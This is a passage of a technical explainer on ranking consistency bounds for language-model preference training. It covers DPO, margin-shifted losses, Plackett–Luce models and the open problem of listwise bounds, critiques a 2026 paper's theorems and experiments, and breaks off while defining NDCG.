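# Extending ranking consistency bounds from pairs to lists of responses in language model preference training

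## What a ranking consistency bound promises

In preference training, developers adjust a language model towards the responses that people prefer. A judge, human or machine, sees several responses to the same prompt and marks which are better. Training then lowers a smooth function, the loss, which is small when the model's scores agree with those marks. Developers want the model to put the responses in the right order, but they cannot train on that directly, because a count of wrong orders jumps from one value to the next and gives the learning algorithm no slope to follow. A consistency bound is a theorem that limits how many ordering mistakes can remain once the loss is low. *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) proved such bounds in April for pairs of responses. The case of longer lists is open.

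### Pairs and lists

A judge might compare two responses, A and B, to the prompt "Explain to a child why the sky is blue." If the judge prefers A, the pairwise label is "A over B". Another judge may disagree, so the theory uses the probability η that a judge prefers A. If seven judges in ten would choose A, then η = 0.7.

When responses C and D are added, a ranked list orders all four, for example B, A, D, C. This is one of 24 possible orders, and it determines which response ranks higher in each of the six pairs. The list length K is the number of responses a judge ranks together, so K = 2 is the pairwise case.

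Researchers have collected ranked lists of responses since at least 2022, when *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* described a labelling interface in which people rank all the outputs for a prompt from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts, drew four models from a pool of 17 to answer each one, and had GPT-4 score the four answers together, from 1 to 5 on each of four qualities. Sorting the answers by average score gives a ranked list, with ties where the averages are equal.

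### Scores, reward models and DPO

A score function h assigns a number h(x, y) to each response y to a prompt x, and the model's ranking sorts responses by that number. Adding the same number to every score for a prompt doesn't change the ranking, so the theory mostly uses the score difference Δh = h(x, y) − h(x, y′) between two responses.

In reward modelling, h is a separate model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual construction: developers take a language model, attach a small linear layer that outputs one number, and fit the result to the comparisons by maximum likelihood. For that they need a formula that turns scores into probabilities of winning, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model:

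$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(h(x,y) - h(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring response has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance. Once the reward model fits the preference data, reinforcement learning trains the language model to write responses that score well.

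Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the reinforcement learning problem, in which the language model (the policy, π) maximises its average reward minus β times its divergence from a fixed reference model. For a reward r the best policy is the reference probability times exp(r/β), divided by a normalising constant Z(x). Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x). The constant is far too expensive to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. The policy therefore supplies its own score function, the scaled log-ratio h(x, y) = β log(π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), and the training loss is

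$$L_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big(1 + e^{-(h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l))}\big)\Big],$$

where y_w is the response the judge preferred and y_l the other one.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that ranking by this h differs from ranking by probability. Suppose the reference model gives the winner a probability of 0.01 and the loser 0.08, and training changes these to 0.02 and 0.04. With β = 0.1, the winner scores about 0.07 and the loser about −0.07, so h ranks the pair correctly, but the model is still twice as likely to write the loser. A consistency bound for DPO applies to the ranking by h.

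### Target loss, surrogate loss and regret

Let the label w be +1 if the judge preferred y and −1 if the judge preferred y′. The target loss, the error we care about, is 1 when the sign of Δh differs from w and 0 otherwise. (When Δh = 0, its sign is taken to be +1.) For longer lists there are several reasonable target losses, and the choice among them matters a good deal. Training instead minimises a smooth surrogate loss of the form Φ(wΔh). For DPO, this is the logistic loss Φ(u) = log(1 + e^(−u)), with β already included in h.

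The hypothesis set H contains the score functions that the model can represent, such as all those a given network can compute as its weights vary. For one prompt and one pair of responses, the conditional error of a score function h is its target loss averaged over the judges' differing preferences. With η = 0.7, a score function that puts A first has conditional error 0.3, and one that puts B first has 0.7. Conditional regret is the difference between a function's conditional error and the lowest available, so the second function's regret is 0.4. Regret excludes the 0.3 error that no score function can avoid on this pair.

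The error R(h) is the average of the conditional error over all prompts and pairs. The regret of h is R(h) − R*(H), where R*(H) is the lowest error that any function in H attains. The surrogate versions have a subscript Φ. All these errors are averages over the whole distribution of prompts, responses and judges, so a finite training set adds a statistical term.

### Two kinds of guarantee

The classical guarantee is Bayes consistency. A surrogate is Bayes consistent if, for any sequence of functions whose surrogate error approaches its lowest possible value, the target error also approaches its lowest possible value. Both minimums are taken over all measurable functions, which in practice means every function one could write down, however complicated. The logistic loss is Bayes consistent for pairs, and Wills and colleagues show that the shortfall in pairwise accuracy is at most √(2t), where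 t is the excess logistic loss. An excess of 0.02 caps the shortfall at 0.2, and lowering the cap to 0.02 requires an excess of 0.0002. Their inequality covers any function of the prompt and the two responses, including functions that can't be produced by giving each response a single score.

Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, explains why Bayes consistency is not enough for training an actual model. It describes only the limit, which training does not reach, and it assumes training over all measurable functions, which no one does. A rate such as √(2t) solves the first problem but not the second, because t then includes the approximation error, which is the gap between the best function in H and the best function of any kind. If that gap is 0.08 on the logistic loss, the bound is still √0.16 = 0.4 after perfect training within H. Zhong also cites evidence that the choice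 of class matters in practice. In experiments by Long and Servedio, losses that were consistent for the class in use, though not Bayes-consistent, did much better than a Bayes-consistent one.

An H-consistency bound takes the class as given and holds at every level of loss. In the form that Mohri and Zhong use, it is an inequality that holds for every h in H:

$$R(h) - R^*(H) + M(H) \;\le\; \Gamma\big(R_\Phi(h) - R_\Phi^*(H) + M_\Phi(H)\big).$$

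Here Γ is a non-decreasing, concave function with Γ(0) = 0, and M(H) and M_Φ(H) are the minimizability gaps for the target and the surrogate. The bound limits how much more often h misorders pairs than the best function in the class does, plus the target gap. This total is at most Γ(x), where x is the amount by which the training loss of h exceeds the best in the class, plus the surrogate gap. A useful Γ also shrinks towards zero as its argument does. A function that jumps to 1 just after zero meets the formal conditions and satisfies any pairwise bound, since no error rate exceeds 1, but the resulting bound is uninformative. The pairwise theorems address whether neural networks admit a more informative Γ.

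### Where the gaps come from

The minimizability gap is the lowest average loss that one function in H can reach, minus the average of the lowest losses that functions in H can reach on each input separately:

$$M(H) = R^*(H) - \mathbb{E}\big[C^*(H)\big],$$

where C*(H) is the best conditional error in the class at a given prompt and pair. It enters through the method of proof. One shows first that at each single pair the conditional regret on the target is at most Γ of the conditional regret on the surrogate. Then one averages over pairs, and the concavity of Γ lets the average move inside it. But the average of the conditional regrets is R(h) − E[C*(H)], which is exactly the regret plus the gap.

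In an invented example, two equally common prompts each have a short and a long response. On the first prompt, 80% of judges prefer the short response, and on the second, 80% prefer the long one. The model scores responses by length alone, so the score difference d between short and long can be any number but must be the same on both prompts.

| | Target loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best single function in H | 0.500 | 0.693 |
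| Average of the best on each prompt | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| Minimizability gap | 0.300 | 0.193 |

Whatever d is, the model's ranking matches the majority on one prompt and contradicts it on the other, so it is wrong on half the labels. The logistic loss reaches its minimum, log 2, at d = 0. If the model could fit each prompt separately, it could reach an error of 0.2 and a logistic loss of 0.500 on each, with d = ±1.386.

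The square-root rate holds for each pair, and d can take any value, so Γ(t) = √(2t) is valid for this class. If training succeeds completely, the surrogate regret is zero. The right side of the bound is then √(2 × 0.193), about 0.62, and the left side is the target regret plus 0.30, so the theorem caps the target regret at about 0.32. The true target regret is zero because every function in the class does equally badly. The whole 0.32 is therefore slack from the gaps, and further training cannot remove it.

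According to *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024), the gap is zero when H contains all measurable functions, and it never exceeds the approximation error. It can be smaller than that error. Suppose there is only one prompt, with the same 80% majority, and the model cannot produce a score difference above 0.5. Its best logistic loss is then 0.574 against an ideal 0.500, so the approximation error is 0.074. The gap is still zero, because with one prompt the model never has to accept a higher loss on one input to lower it on another. More generally, according to Mohri and Zhong, the gap for the logistic loss is zero if judges follow the Bradley–Terry model and the true reward function belongs to H.

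### From Bradley–Terry to Plackett–Luce

The usual extension of Bradley–Terry to lists is the Plackett–Luce model. It builds a ranking from the top down. The first place goes to a response with probability proportional to the exponential of its score, the second place goes by the same rule to one of the responses left, and so on. If τ(k) is the response in place k, then

$$P(\tau \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\exp h(x, y_{\tau(k)})}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} \exp h(x, y_{\tau(j)})}.$$

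When K = 2, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Adding the same constant to all the scores again leaves its value unchanged, as Rafailov and colleagues prove.

Suppose three responses A, B and C have scores log 4, log 2 and 0, whose exponentials are 4, 2 and 1. A comes first with probability 4/7, and B then beats C with probability 2/3, so the order A, B, C has probability 8/21.

| Order | Calculation | Probability |
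|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4/7 × 2/3 | 0.381 |
| B, A, C | 2/7 × 4/5 | 0.229 |
| A, C, B | 4/7 × 1/3 | 0.190 |
| C, A, B | 1/7 × 4/6 | 0.095 |
| B, C, A | 2/7 × 1/5 | 0.057 |
| C, B, A | 1/7 × 2/6 | 0.048 |

A ranks above B in three of these orders, and their probabilities add up to 2/3, the same probability Bradley–Terry gives for A being preferred to B when only those two are compared. Pairs within a Plackett–Luce list thus have the same preference probabilities as they would alone. But the most likely order occurs only 38% of the time, so even a perfect score function will usually rank the whole list differently from a judge.

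Training on lists needs no new idea, because Z(x) cancels at every stage of the product. Rafailov and colleagues gave a list version of DPO in the appendix to their original paper.

### The open problem

Mohri and Zhong end by listing listwise ranking, online exploration and cyclic preferences as future directions. They do not specify a ranking error, a training loss or a set of assumptions for the listwise problem, which can be stated as follows. A distribution generates prompts, K ≥ 3 responses to each, and an observed ranking of those responses. The extension needs a target loss that compares the model's order with the observed one, and a surrogate loss that an optimiser can lower. The task is to find a function Γ, tending to zero as its argument does, for which the H-consistency inequality holds for every h in H and every distribution in a stated family, where H is a restricted class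 such as one formed by neural networks. The bound may include an extra term for a margin, a minimum score difference required in training, because the pairwise bound for neural networks has one. At K = 2 it should reduce to a pairwise bound. No such result appears to have been published by early December 2026.

The question matters because many training sets hold several ranked responses per prompt. The pairwise convention, which *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) follows for its baseline, is to rank five responses and train on only the top and bottom ones, using one of the ten possible comparisons. Developers who train on the full list instead don't yet have a bound of this kind linking a low training loss to a well-ordered list.

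## The pairwise bound and the margin it needs

Two responses that differ by one comma will usually get almost the same score. Mohri and Zhong (ICML 2026) prove that such pairs rule out a useful H-consistency bound for the standard training losses. They recover bounds by requiring the scores of two responses to differ by at least a margin γ. Only some of the paper's conclusions depend on this margin, which matters when extending the argument to lists.

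### One near-identical pair

The negative result, Theorem 4.3, applies to any class H that meets three conditions. H contains the zero function, which gives every response a score of 0. H is regular, meaning that for any pair and either label, some function in H ranks the pair as the label does. H is also equicontinuous in Mohri and Zhong's weak sense, which requires only that for every ε > 0, some prompt has two different responses whose scores differ by less than ε under every function in H. For such a class, if a non-decreasing function Γ, continuous at zero, satisfies the H-consistency inequality for every h in H and every distribution, then Γ(t) ≥ 1 for all t ≥ 0, so the bound is vacuous.

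The proof uses a distribution with a single prompt and two near-identical responses, y and y′, where every judge prefers y′. Both minimizability gaps are zero because there is only one input. The zero function gives Δh = 0, which counts as ranking y first, so its error is 1. Some other function in H has error 0, so the zero function's target regret is 1.

But its surrogate regret is tiny. The logistic loss at a tie is log 2, or 0.693. With ε = 0.01, no function in H can separate the two responses by more than 0.01, so none has a loss below log(1 + e^(−0.01)), which is 0.688. The zero function's loss is therefore within 0.005 of the best in the class, yet it ranks the pair wrongly every time, so Γ(0.005) ≥ 1. Smaller values of ε give the same bound at points closer to zero, so Γ(0) ≥ 1 by continuity.

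The tie only simplifies the argument. If every judge prefers y instead, regularity guarantees a function that gives y the strictly lower score and has logistic regret at most ε.

The theorem is about regret, though the paper's wording sometimes obscures this. According to the abstract, minimising the surrogate loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high, and Mohri and Zhong write in their lay summary that a model can appear to perform perfectly on the surrogate and still rank wrongly. But in the proof the loss stays at about 0.69. A misranked pair always has a logistic loss of at least log 2, so an average loss of 0.1 allows an error rate of at most 0.1/0.693, or 14.4%, even without a margin. The theorem shows that a loss as low as this class allows does not guarantee a ranking as good as this class allows. This still matters, because judges disagree and the loss on real preference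 data does not go to zero.

The theorem also covers every distribution, including one that contains only a near-identical pair. If such pairs make up 2% of the data, mistakes on them add at most 0.02 to the error rate. A bound for a restricted family of distributions could use this limit.

### Abstaining on close pairs

The negative result is older than its application to language models. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) showed in *H-Consistency Bounds for Pairwise Misranking Loss Surrogates* that score-based ranking has no meaningful H-consistency bound for most hypothesis classes used in practice, including linear models and neural networks. They gave the one-pair proof in a companion paper, *Ranking with Abstention*. Theorem 4.3 applies that proof to two responses to the same prompt, in place of two inputs x and x′.

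Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Ranking with Abstention*, also offer a remedy. The model declines to rank any pair of inputs closer together than a threshold δ and pays a fixed cost c for each such pair. (They write γ for this threshold, but it is a distance between inputs, whereas the margin is a difference between scores.) For linear models whose weight vector has norm at most W, some function in the class can separate any remaining pair by at least Wδ. That is enough for a bound. With the hinge loss, Φ(u) = max(0, 1 − u), the bound has

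$$\Gamma(t) = \frac{t}{\min(W\delta,\,1)}.$$

If W = 2 and δ = 0.25, a surrogate regret of 0.01 limits the target regret to 0.02, apart from the gaps. For networks with one hidden layer, W becomes ΛW, where Λ limits the total size of the output weights. The class only has to be able to separate the remaining pairs, so individual functions in it may still produce ties.

The experiment gives the remedy weak support. Mao and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 image network to rank CIFAR-10 images by class number, using the exponential loss. Without abstention, it misranked 8.33% of pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points between runs. With a threshold of 0.7 and a penalty of 0.1 for each abstention, the average loss was 8.25%, an improvement smaller than that standard deviation. Raising the threshold to 0.9 increased the average loss to 8.54%, or to 32.28% with a penalty of 0.5.

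### A hard margin

Mohri and Zhong keep every pair in the target loss and restrict the class instead. Theorem 5.1 requires that every function in H separate every two responses by at least γ, and that for every pair H contain functions with a difference of exactly γ and exactly −γ. For any convex, non-increasing Φ, the bound is then

$$R(h) - R^*(H) + M(H) \;\le\; \frac{R_\Phi(h) - R_\Phi^*(H) + M_\Phi(H)}{\Phi(-\gamma) - \Phi(\gamma)}.$$

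The proof compares conditional regrets on one pair of responses, y and y′. Suppose the probability η that a judge prefers y to y′ is at least 1/2. Then a function that ranks y first has no target regret, and one that ranks y′ first has a target regret of η − (1 − η) = 2η − 1.

On the surrogate side, the average loss at a score difference u is

$$g(u) = \eta\,\Phi(u) + (1-\eta)\,\Phi(-u).$$

When u is negative, making it more negative never lowers g. The first term rises and the second falls, but a convex, non-increasing Φ is at least as steep at u as at −u, and the first term also has the larger weight. A function that misranks the pair must have u ≤ −γ, so its loss is at least g(−γ). The best loss in the class is at most g(γ), because H contains a function with that difference. Subtracting gives

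$$g(-\gamma) - g(\gamma) = (2\eta - 1)\,\big[\Phi(-\gamma) - \Phi(\gamma)\big].$$

The surrogate regret is therefore at least the target regret times a fixed factor. Dividing by the factor and averaging over pairs gives the theorem.

For η = 0.7, γ = 1 and the logistic loss, g(−1) is 1.013 and g(1) is 0.613. Their difference, 0.4, equals the target regret because the factor here is 1. In general the logistic factor is βγ, so the coefficient for DPO is 1/(βγ), where γ is measured on log-ratios before they are multiplied by β. If h already includes β, the coefficient is 1/γ.

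This bound is linear, whereas Zhong shows that smooth losses without such a restriction have a square-root rate near zero. With β = 0.1 and a log-ratio margin of 5, a surrogate regret of t = 0.02 limits the target regret to 0.04 under the linear bound and to 0.2 under the square-root bound √(2t).

Ordinary networks rarely meet the margin condition. Suppose a model prefers y to y′ for one prompt and y′ to y for another, and its scores vary continuously along a path between the two prompts. By the intermediate value theorem, the score difference is zero somewhere on the path, which violates the condition. Mohri and Zhong conclude that the pairwise bound strictly covers only models with one fixed preference order for all prompts, or models with jumps, such as decision trees. They also list networks whose scores are whole multiples of γ, but these qualify only if no two responses get the same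 multiple.

Adding a penalty for small score differences cannot solve this if the training problem must stay convex. A convex penalty that has the same value at score differences d and −d is no larger at zero, their midpoint, so it cannot discourage ties.

### Shifting the loss

Mohri and Zhong therefore keep the hypothesis class and change the loss to a margin-shifted surrogate, Φ(wΔh − γ), which stays high until the preferred response leads by more than γ. With the logistic loss and γ = 1, a correct lead of 1 gives a loss of 0.693, the same as a tie gives without the shift.

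Theorem 6.2 rests on one inequality. If a pair is misranked, then u = wΔh ≤ 0, so u − γ ≤ −γ, and the shifted loss is at least Φ(−γ). Dividing the shifted loss by Φ(−γ) thus gives a quantity that is at least 1 on every misranked pair and never negative on the others. The average of this quantity is an upper limit on the ranking error. Subtracting the best conditional errors from both sides yields

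$$R(h) - R^*(H) + M(H) \;\le\; \frac{R_{\Phi_\gamma}(h) - R_{\Phi_\gamma}^*(H) + M_{\Phi_\gamma}(H)}{\Phi(-\gamma)} + A_\gamma(H),$$

$$A_\gamma(H) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[C_{\Phi_\gamma}^*(H)\big]}{\Phi(-\gamma)} - \mathbb{E}\big[C^*(H)\big].$$

The margin approximation gap, A_γ(H), compares the lowest shifted loss that functions in H can reach on each pair, divided by Φ(−γ), with the lowest ranking error they can reach. It is never negative, and further training does not reduce it.

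This argument does not require γ to be positive. At γ = 0, the same steps give a valid bound with coefficient 1/log 2, or 1.44, and its own approximation gap. The additive gap reconciles the theorem with the negative result. On the near-identical pair with ε = 0.01, the gap is at least 0.993 with no margin and at least 0.994 with γ = 1. The shifted bound holds there, but it is as uninformative as any bound that Theorem 4.3 excludes, so adding a margin does not make the bound informative for near-identical pairs.

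A larger margin reduces the coefficient. For the logistic loss, it falls from 1.44 at γ = 0 to 0.76 at γ = 1 and 0.33 at γ = 3. But a larger margin also increases the loss that the coefficient multiplies. For the exponential loss, the two effects cancel exactly, because a shift of γ multiplies the loss by e^γ and divides the coefficient by e^γ. Mohri and Zhong prove this, and also that no coefficient smaller than 1/Φ(−γ) works for every class and distribution.

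They count IPO (identity preference optimisation) among the margin-shifted methods because its squared loss, (u − μ)², includes a target difference μ. This loss increases once u exceeds μ, so it does not meet the theorem's requirement that Φ be non-increasing. The key inequality still holds, because (u − μ)² ≥ μ² whenever u ≤ 0.

### Bounded weights or unbounded scores

Two further results in the paper explain why adding a margin should do little harm when the model is a large network. Theorem 5.5 assumes finitely many pairs, no uncertainty in the labels, and a model that can rank every pair correctly and multiply its logits by any positive number. Such a model can make every score difference arbitrarily large by scaling up its logits. Proposition 7.1 applies the same scaling to the shifted loss and shows that the approximation gap goes to zero. Mohri and Zhong take this to apply to language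 models because the logits of these models have no fixed limit.

But a class that permits such scaling cannot satisfy the assumptions of the negative theorem. If H is regular, then for every pair, some function in H gives a non-zero score difference. If H also contains every positive multiple of that function, the difference can be arbitrarily large, so no pair has a difference below ε for every function in H. Theorem 4.3 and the unbounded-logit argument therefore apply to different classes, and one cannot combine them to show that DPO needs a margin and that the margin has no downside for the same model.

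The unbounded class doesn't need a margin. If functions in H can give each pair any non-zero score difference, the standard square-root bound for the logistic loss, Γ(t) = √(2t), holds, as it did for the model that scores responses by length alone. The minimizability gaps may still be large, but Γ(t) goes to zero as t does.

Equicontinuity requires the functions in a class to share a limit on how fast their scores can change. Mohri and Zhong say that language models satisfy it because they are continuous maps, but the continuity of each function doesn't guarantee a shared limit. Mao and colleagues get that limit by bounding the weights. A model trained in a short fine-tuning run from a fixed starting point, with few adjustable parameters, probably comes closer to this bounded case.

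The argument also has a finite version. Vocabularies are finite, so if prompts and responses have a maximum length, the number of pairs is finite too. Each pair has a largest score difference that the class can produce, and regularity makes the smallest of these values, ε₀, positive. Theorem 4.3 no longer applies, but its proof still shows that Γ must reach 1 by t = ε₀/2 for the logistic loss. If ε₀ is 0.001, a bound that holds for all distributions is useless until the surrogate regret falls below 0.0005.

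### Limited score range and heavy tails

Suppose now that no function in H can produce a score difference above B, and that the margin γ exceeds B. Even a model that ranks every pair correctly then has a shifted loss of at least Φ(B − γ) on each of them, and the approximation gap is at least

$$\rho = \frac{\Phi(B-\gamma)}{\Phi(-\gamma)}$$

when labels are certain. Mohri and Zhong call this ratio the margin-capacity profile and use it to order losses by their tails, that is, by how fast they grow as a pair becomes more badly misranked. For the polynomial hinge losses max(0, 1 − u)^k, the profile is (1 − B/(1 + γ))^k. For the logistic loss, whose tail is a straight line, it is roughly 1 − B/γ. With B = 1 and γ = 3, the exact values are 0.75 for the hinge loss, 0.70 for the logistic loss, 0.56 for the squared hinge and 0.42 for the cubic hinge.

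So heavier tails give smaller gaps at a given margin, as the paper states. The formula does not support the paper's further claim that, at large margins, the profile decays to zero for polynomial losses but tends to 1 for bounded losses. For a fixed B, the profile tends to 1 for every k. The cubic profile, for example, rises from 0.42 at γ = 3 to 0.73 at γ = 9 and 0.97 at γ = 99. No loss in the family therefore benefits from a margin far beyond the model's range.

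For the logistic loss, Mohri and Zhong derive a best margin of about B + (1/β) log(ε/(βB)), where ε is now the remaining surrogate regret. With β = 1, B = 10 and ε = 0.1, this formula gives 5.4, while minimising their expression numerically gives 6.1. Both values are well inside the range.

### Noisy labels

The calculations so far assume that judges always agree. When they disagree, the approximation gap has a positive lower bound for every choice of margin. Mohri and Zhong do not work out this case, but the calculation for the hinge loss takes a few lines.

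Take one pair with η > 1/2 and a class with ample score range. The average shifted hinge loss at score difference u is

$$\eta\,(1+\gamma-u) + (1-\eta)\,(1+\gamma+u) = (1+\gamma) - (2\eta-1)\,u$$

for u between −(1 + γ) and 1 + γ. It is lowest at u = 1 + γ, where it equals 2(1 − η)(1 + γ). Dividing by Φ(−γ) = 1 + γ leaves 2(1 − η), and subtracting the unavoidable ranking error 1 − η leaves a gap of 1 − η. The margin has dropped out.

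On this pair, the regret of any score function is at most 2η − 1, so the bound can be informative only if 1 − η < 2η − 1, which means η > 2/3. When 60% of judges prefer y, the gap is 0.4 and the largest possible regret is 0.2, so the theorem rules out no score function, however well training goes. Over many pairs, the hinge gap equals the average share of judges in the minority. If that share is 20%, the bound still allows an error rate of 40%, even after perfect training and with no minimizability gap in the surrogate.

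Noise also disrupts the ordering by tails. The table shows the approximation gap at γ = 3, first with noise-free labels and a score range of 1, then with noisy labels (η = 0.7) and an ample score range.

| | Certain labels, B = 1 | η = 0.7, ample range |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Logistic | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Squared hinge | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Cubic hinge | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Largest possible regret | 1.00 | 0.40 |

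The second column reverses the order of the first because a heavy tail penalises the model severely for the 30% of judges it must contradict. Only the hinge bound is informative in that column. The squared hinge bound becomes informative only when η is above 3/4, the cubic hinge bound above about 0.77, and the logistic bound above about 0.75 when γ = 1. A claim that heavy-tailed losses have better guarantees should therefore come with a statement about label noise.

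Theorem 5.1 addresses noisy labels, although Mohri and Zhong do not present it that way. Its bound has no approximation gap and holds for every η, but it requires a hard margin on every function in H, which excludes the scores that best fit judges who disagree. At η = 0.6, the logistic loss reaches its minimum of 0.673 at a score difference of 0.405. With a hard margin of 1, the lowest loss for a correct ranking is 0.713, which is worse than the 0.693 of a tie. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a score difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% preference when the true figure is 60%, so a model in this class can rank well, but its scores overstate how much judges agree.

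One can instead assume that the noise is limited. If scores are unbounded and at least 60% of judges agree on every pair, the regret on a misranked pair is at least 0.2. The square-root inequality then implies a linear one, with target regret at most 10t. At t = 0.002 this gives 0.02, compared with 0.063 from √(2t). Classification theory has finer conditions of this kind. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds*, derive better bounds under Tsybakov's condition, which limits how often labels are close to evenly split. Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Beyond Tsybakov*, obtain the same exponents, between square-root and linear, from a weaker condition that depends on how the given function differs from the ideal classifier.

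### Margins that follow the meaning

A uniform margin makes the same demand on two paraphrases as on a correct answer and a wrong one. Structure-aware DPO, or SA-DPO, scales the margin to the distance d(y, y′) between the responses:

$$L_{\text{SA-DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big(1 + e^{-(w\,\Delta h \,-\, \tau\, d(y,y'))}\big)\Big].$$

In the main experiments, d is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the responses' embeddings (vectors that represent their meaning), and τ is about 3.4. Two responses with similarity 0.95 have a margin of 0.17, and two with similarity 0.5 have a margin of 1.7. Mohri and Zhong suggest other choices of d, such as edit distance for code or the difference between the scores a trusted reward model gives the two responses.

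Other methods set margins differently. SimPO uses a constant margin, scores a response by its average log-probability per token, and drops the reference model. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) combines margins based on preference strength with a learned scale for each prompt. *AMaPO* (2025) uses an adaptive margin, with ranking accuracy as its main measure.

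Theorem 6.6, the guarantee for structure-aware margins, covers a loss in which each pair's term is divided by Φ(−τd). The SA-DPO objective has no such division, so the theorem does not directly apply to it. In the example above, the pair with similarity 0.95 gets a weight of 1.28 and the pair with similarity 0.5 gets 0.54, so the theorem's loss weights the near-paraphrase more than twice as heavily. This runs against the stated purpose of concentrating training on pairs that differ in meaning.

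The proof of Theorem 6.2 is easily adapted to give a bound for the actual objective. Since τd is never negative, Φ(−τd) is at least Φ(0) = log 2, and the proof holds with coefficient 1.44. This also weakens the paper's argument for reweighting. The paper argues that the uniform coefficient becomes very large when the data contain a pair with almost no margin, but for the logistic loss it rises only to 1.44.

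### The experiments

Mohri and Zhong fine-tuned all their models with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, and ran each training comparison five times. In the synonym test, they trained Llama-3-8B on 100 synthetic pairs of responses that had the same meaning but slightly different wording. DPO ended at a loss of 0.1695 and SA-DPO at 0.003. Mohri and Zhong attribute DPO's stall to the margin it enforces on synonyms, which SA-DPO relaxes.

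The reported score differences don't fit that explanation. The average difference was about 1.70 for DPO and 6.32 for SA-DPO, so SA-DPO separated the synonyms far more. Standard DPO also has no margin to relax. At any given score difference, the SA-DPO loss is at least as high as the DPO loss, because SA-DPO subtracts a non-negative margin from the difference. SA-DPO reached a lower loss only by pushing the scores further apart, which it was supposed to prevent.

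The test of the loss ordering used Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference data, a margin of 1 and a small LoRA rank of 8 to limit what the model could fit. After 550 steps, ranking accuracy was 71.6% for the logistic loss, 94.5% for IPO's squared loss and 99.7% for the cubic hinge, which is the order that the profile predicts. The paper does not specify whether the accuracy is on training pairs or held-out ones, but 99.7% agreement with human preference labels suggests training pairs. The cubic hinge may also have scored higher because its slope at a tie is 12, compared with 0.73 for the logistic loss with β = 1, which could make it fit the data faster with the same learning rate and number of steps. The size of this effect depends on how far the optimiser evens out such differences.

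For a more realistic comparison, Mohri and Zhong trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Argilla's DPO-Mix-7k. They chose SimPO's margin of 0.7 by searching on validation data and set τ so that SA-DPO had the same average margin. They then split the test pairs at the median semantic distance into distinct and ambiguous halves.

| Ranking accuracy (%) | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
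|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, distinct | 76.6 | 78.0 | 79.0 |
| UltraFeedback, ambiguous | 71.6 | 72.2 | 73.4 |
| UltraFeedback, most ambiguous 20% | 59.0 | 65.0 | 70.0 |
| DPO-Mix-7k, distinct | 77.4 | 78.7 | 79.8 |
| DPO-Mix-7k, ambiguous | 72.7 | 73.3 | 74.6 |

SA-DPO is ahead in every row, usually by about one point over SimPO and two over DPO, with standard deviations of around half a point. Its 11-point gain over DPO on the most ambiguous pairs is hard to reconcile with the row above, where it gained only 1.8 points on the ambiguous half. If the most ambiguous pairs are a fifth of that half, they alone add 2.2 points to its average gain, so SA-DPO must have done about half a point worse than DPO on the other ambiguous pairs. If they are a fifth of all test pairs, it must have done about four points worse.

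SimPO differs from SA-DPO in its scores as well as its margin, so this comparison does not isolate the benefit of varying the margin. A run of DPO with a constant margin of 0.7 would isolate it, but the paper does not report one.

On the Qwen model, Mohri and Zhong also measured how often the learned score difference on test pairs exceeded a target margin. The rates were 58.0% for DPO, 63.0% for SimPO and 72.3% for SA-DPO, and they interpret SA-DPO's higher rate as a smaller approximation gap. The rates are comparable only if all three methods had the same target, which the paper describes only as a "robust target margin proxy". A target that shrinks for similar responses is easier to meet. SimPO's per-token scores are also on a different scale from DPO's log-ratios.

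The Qwen models generated responses to 200 held-out prompts. PairRM, a model trained to compare responses, ranked SA-DPO's above standard DPO's in 58.5% of comparisons. If each prompt counts once, that is 117 wins in 200, with a 95% interval of roughly 52% to 65%. The advantage over DPO is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The paper does not report a similar comparison with SimPO.

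## Choosing what counts as an error in a ranked list

With two responses, a model either puts the better one first or doesn't, so Mohri and Zhong had no target loss to choose. A longer list can be partly right, and there are several ways to count its mistakes. When annotators disagree, the best order depends on the count. So does the chance of finding that order by the usual method, which is to give each response one score, minimise a convex loss and sort. (A convex loss, such as the logistic loss, has no false minimum in which an optimiser could get stuck.)

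### Four ways to count

Let r(i) be the place of response i in the observed ranking and r̂(i) its place in the model's ranking, with 1 at the top. The symbol **1**[·] equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

Permutation error is 1 unless the two orders match completely:

$$L_{\text{perm}} = \mathbf{1}\big[\hat r \neq r\big].$$

Pairwise disagreement is the number of pairs that the model's order reverses. Dividing it by K(K−1)/2 gives the share of pairs:

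$$L_{\text{pair}} = \sum_{i,j:\; r(i)<r(j)} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat r(i) > \hat r(j)\big].$$

Top-1 error is 1 if the response that the model ranks first is not the observed winner. Top-k error is 1 if the model's first k responses do not match the observed first k in the same order. *Statistical Consistency of Top-k Ranking* (2009) bases its target loss on top-k error, grouping all rankings that have the same first k responses in the same order. Precision at k is a looser measure that ignores the order within the top k and counts how many of the model's top k responses belong there.

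NDCG, or normalised discounted cumulative gain, comes from web search. Each response has a gain G_i that reflects its quality, and the gain counts for less the further down the model puts it:

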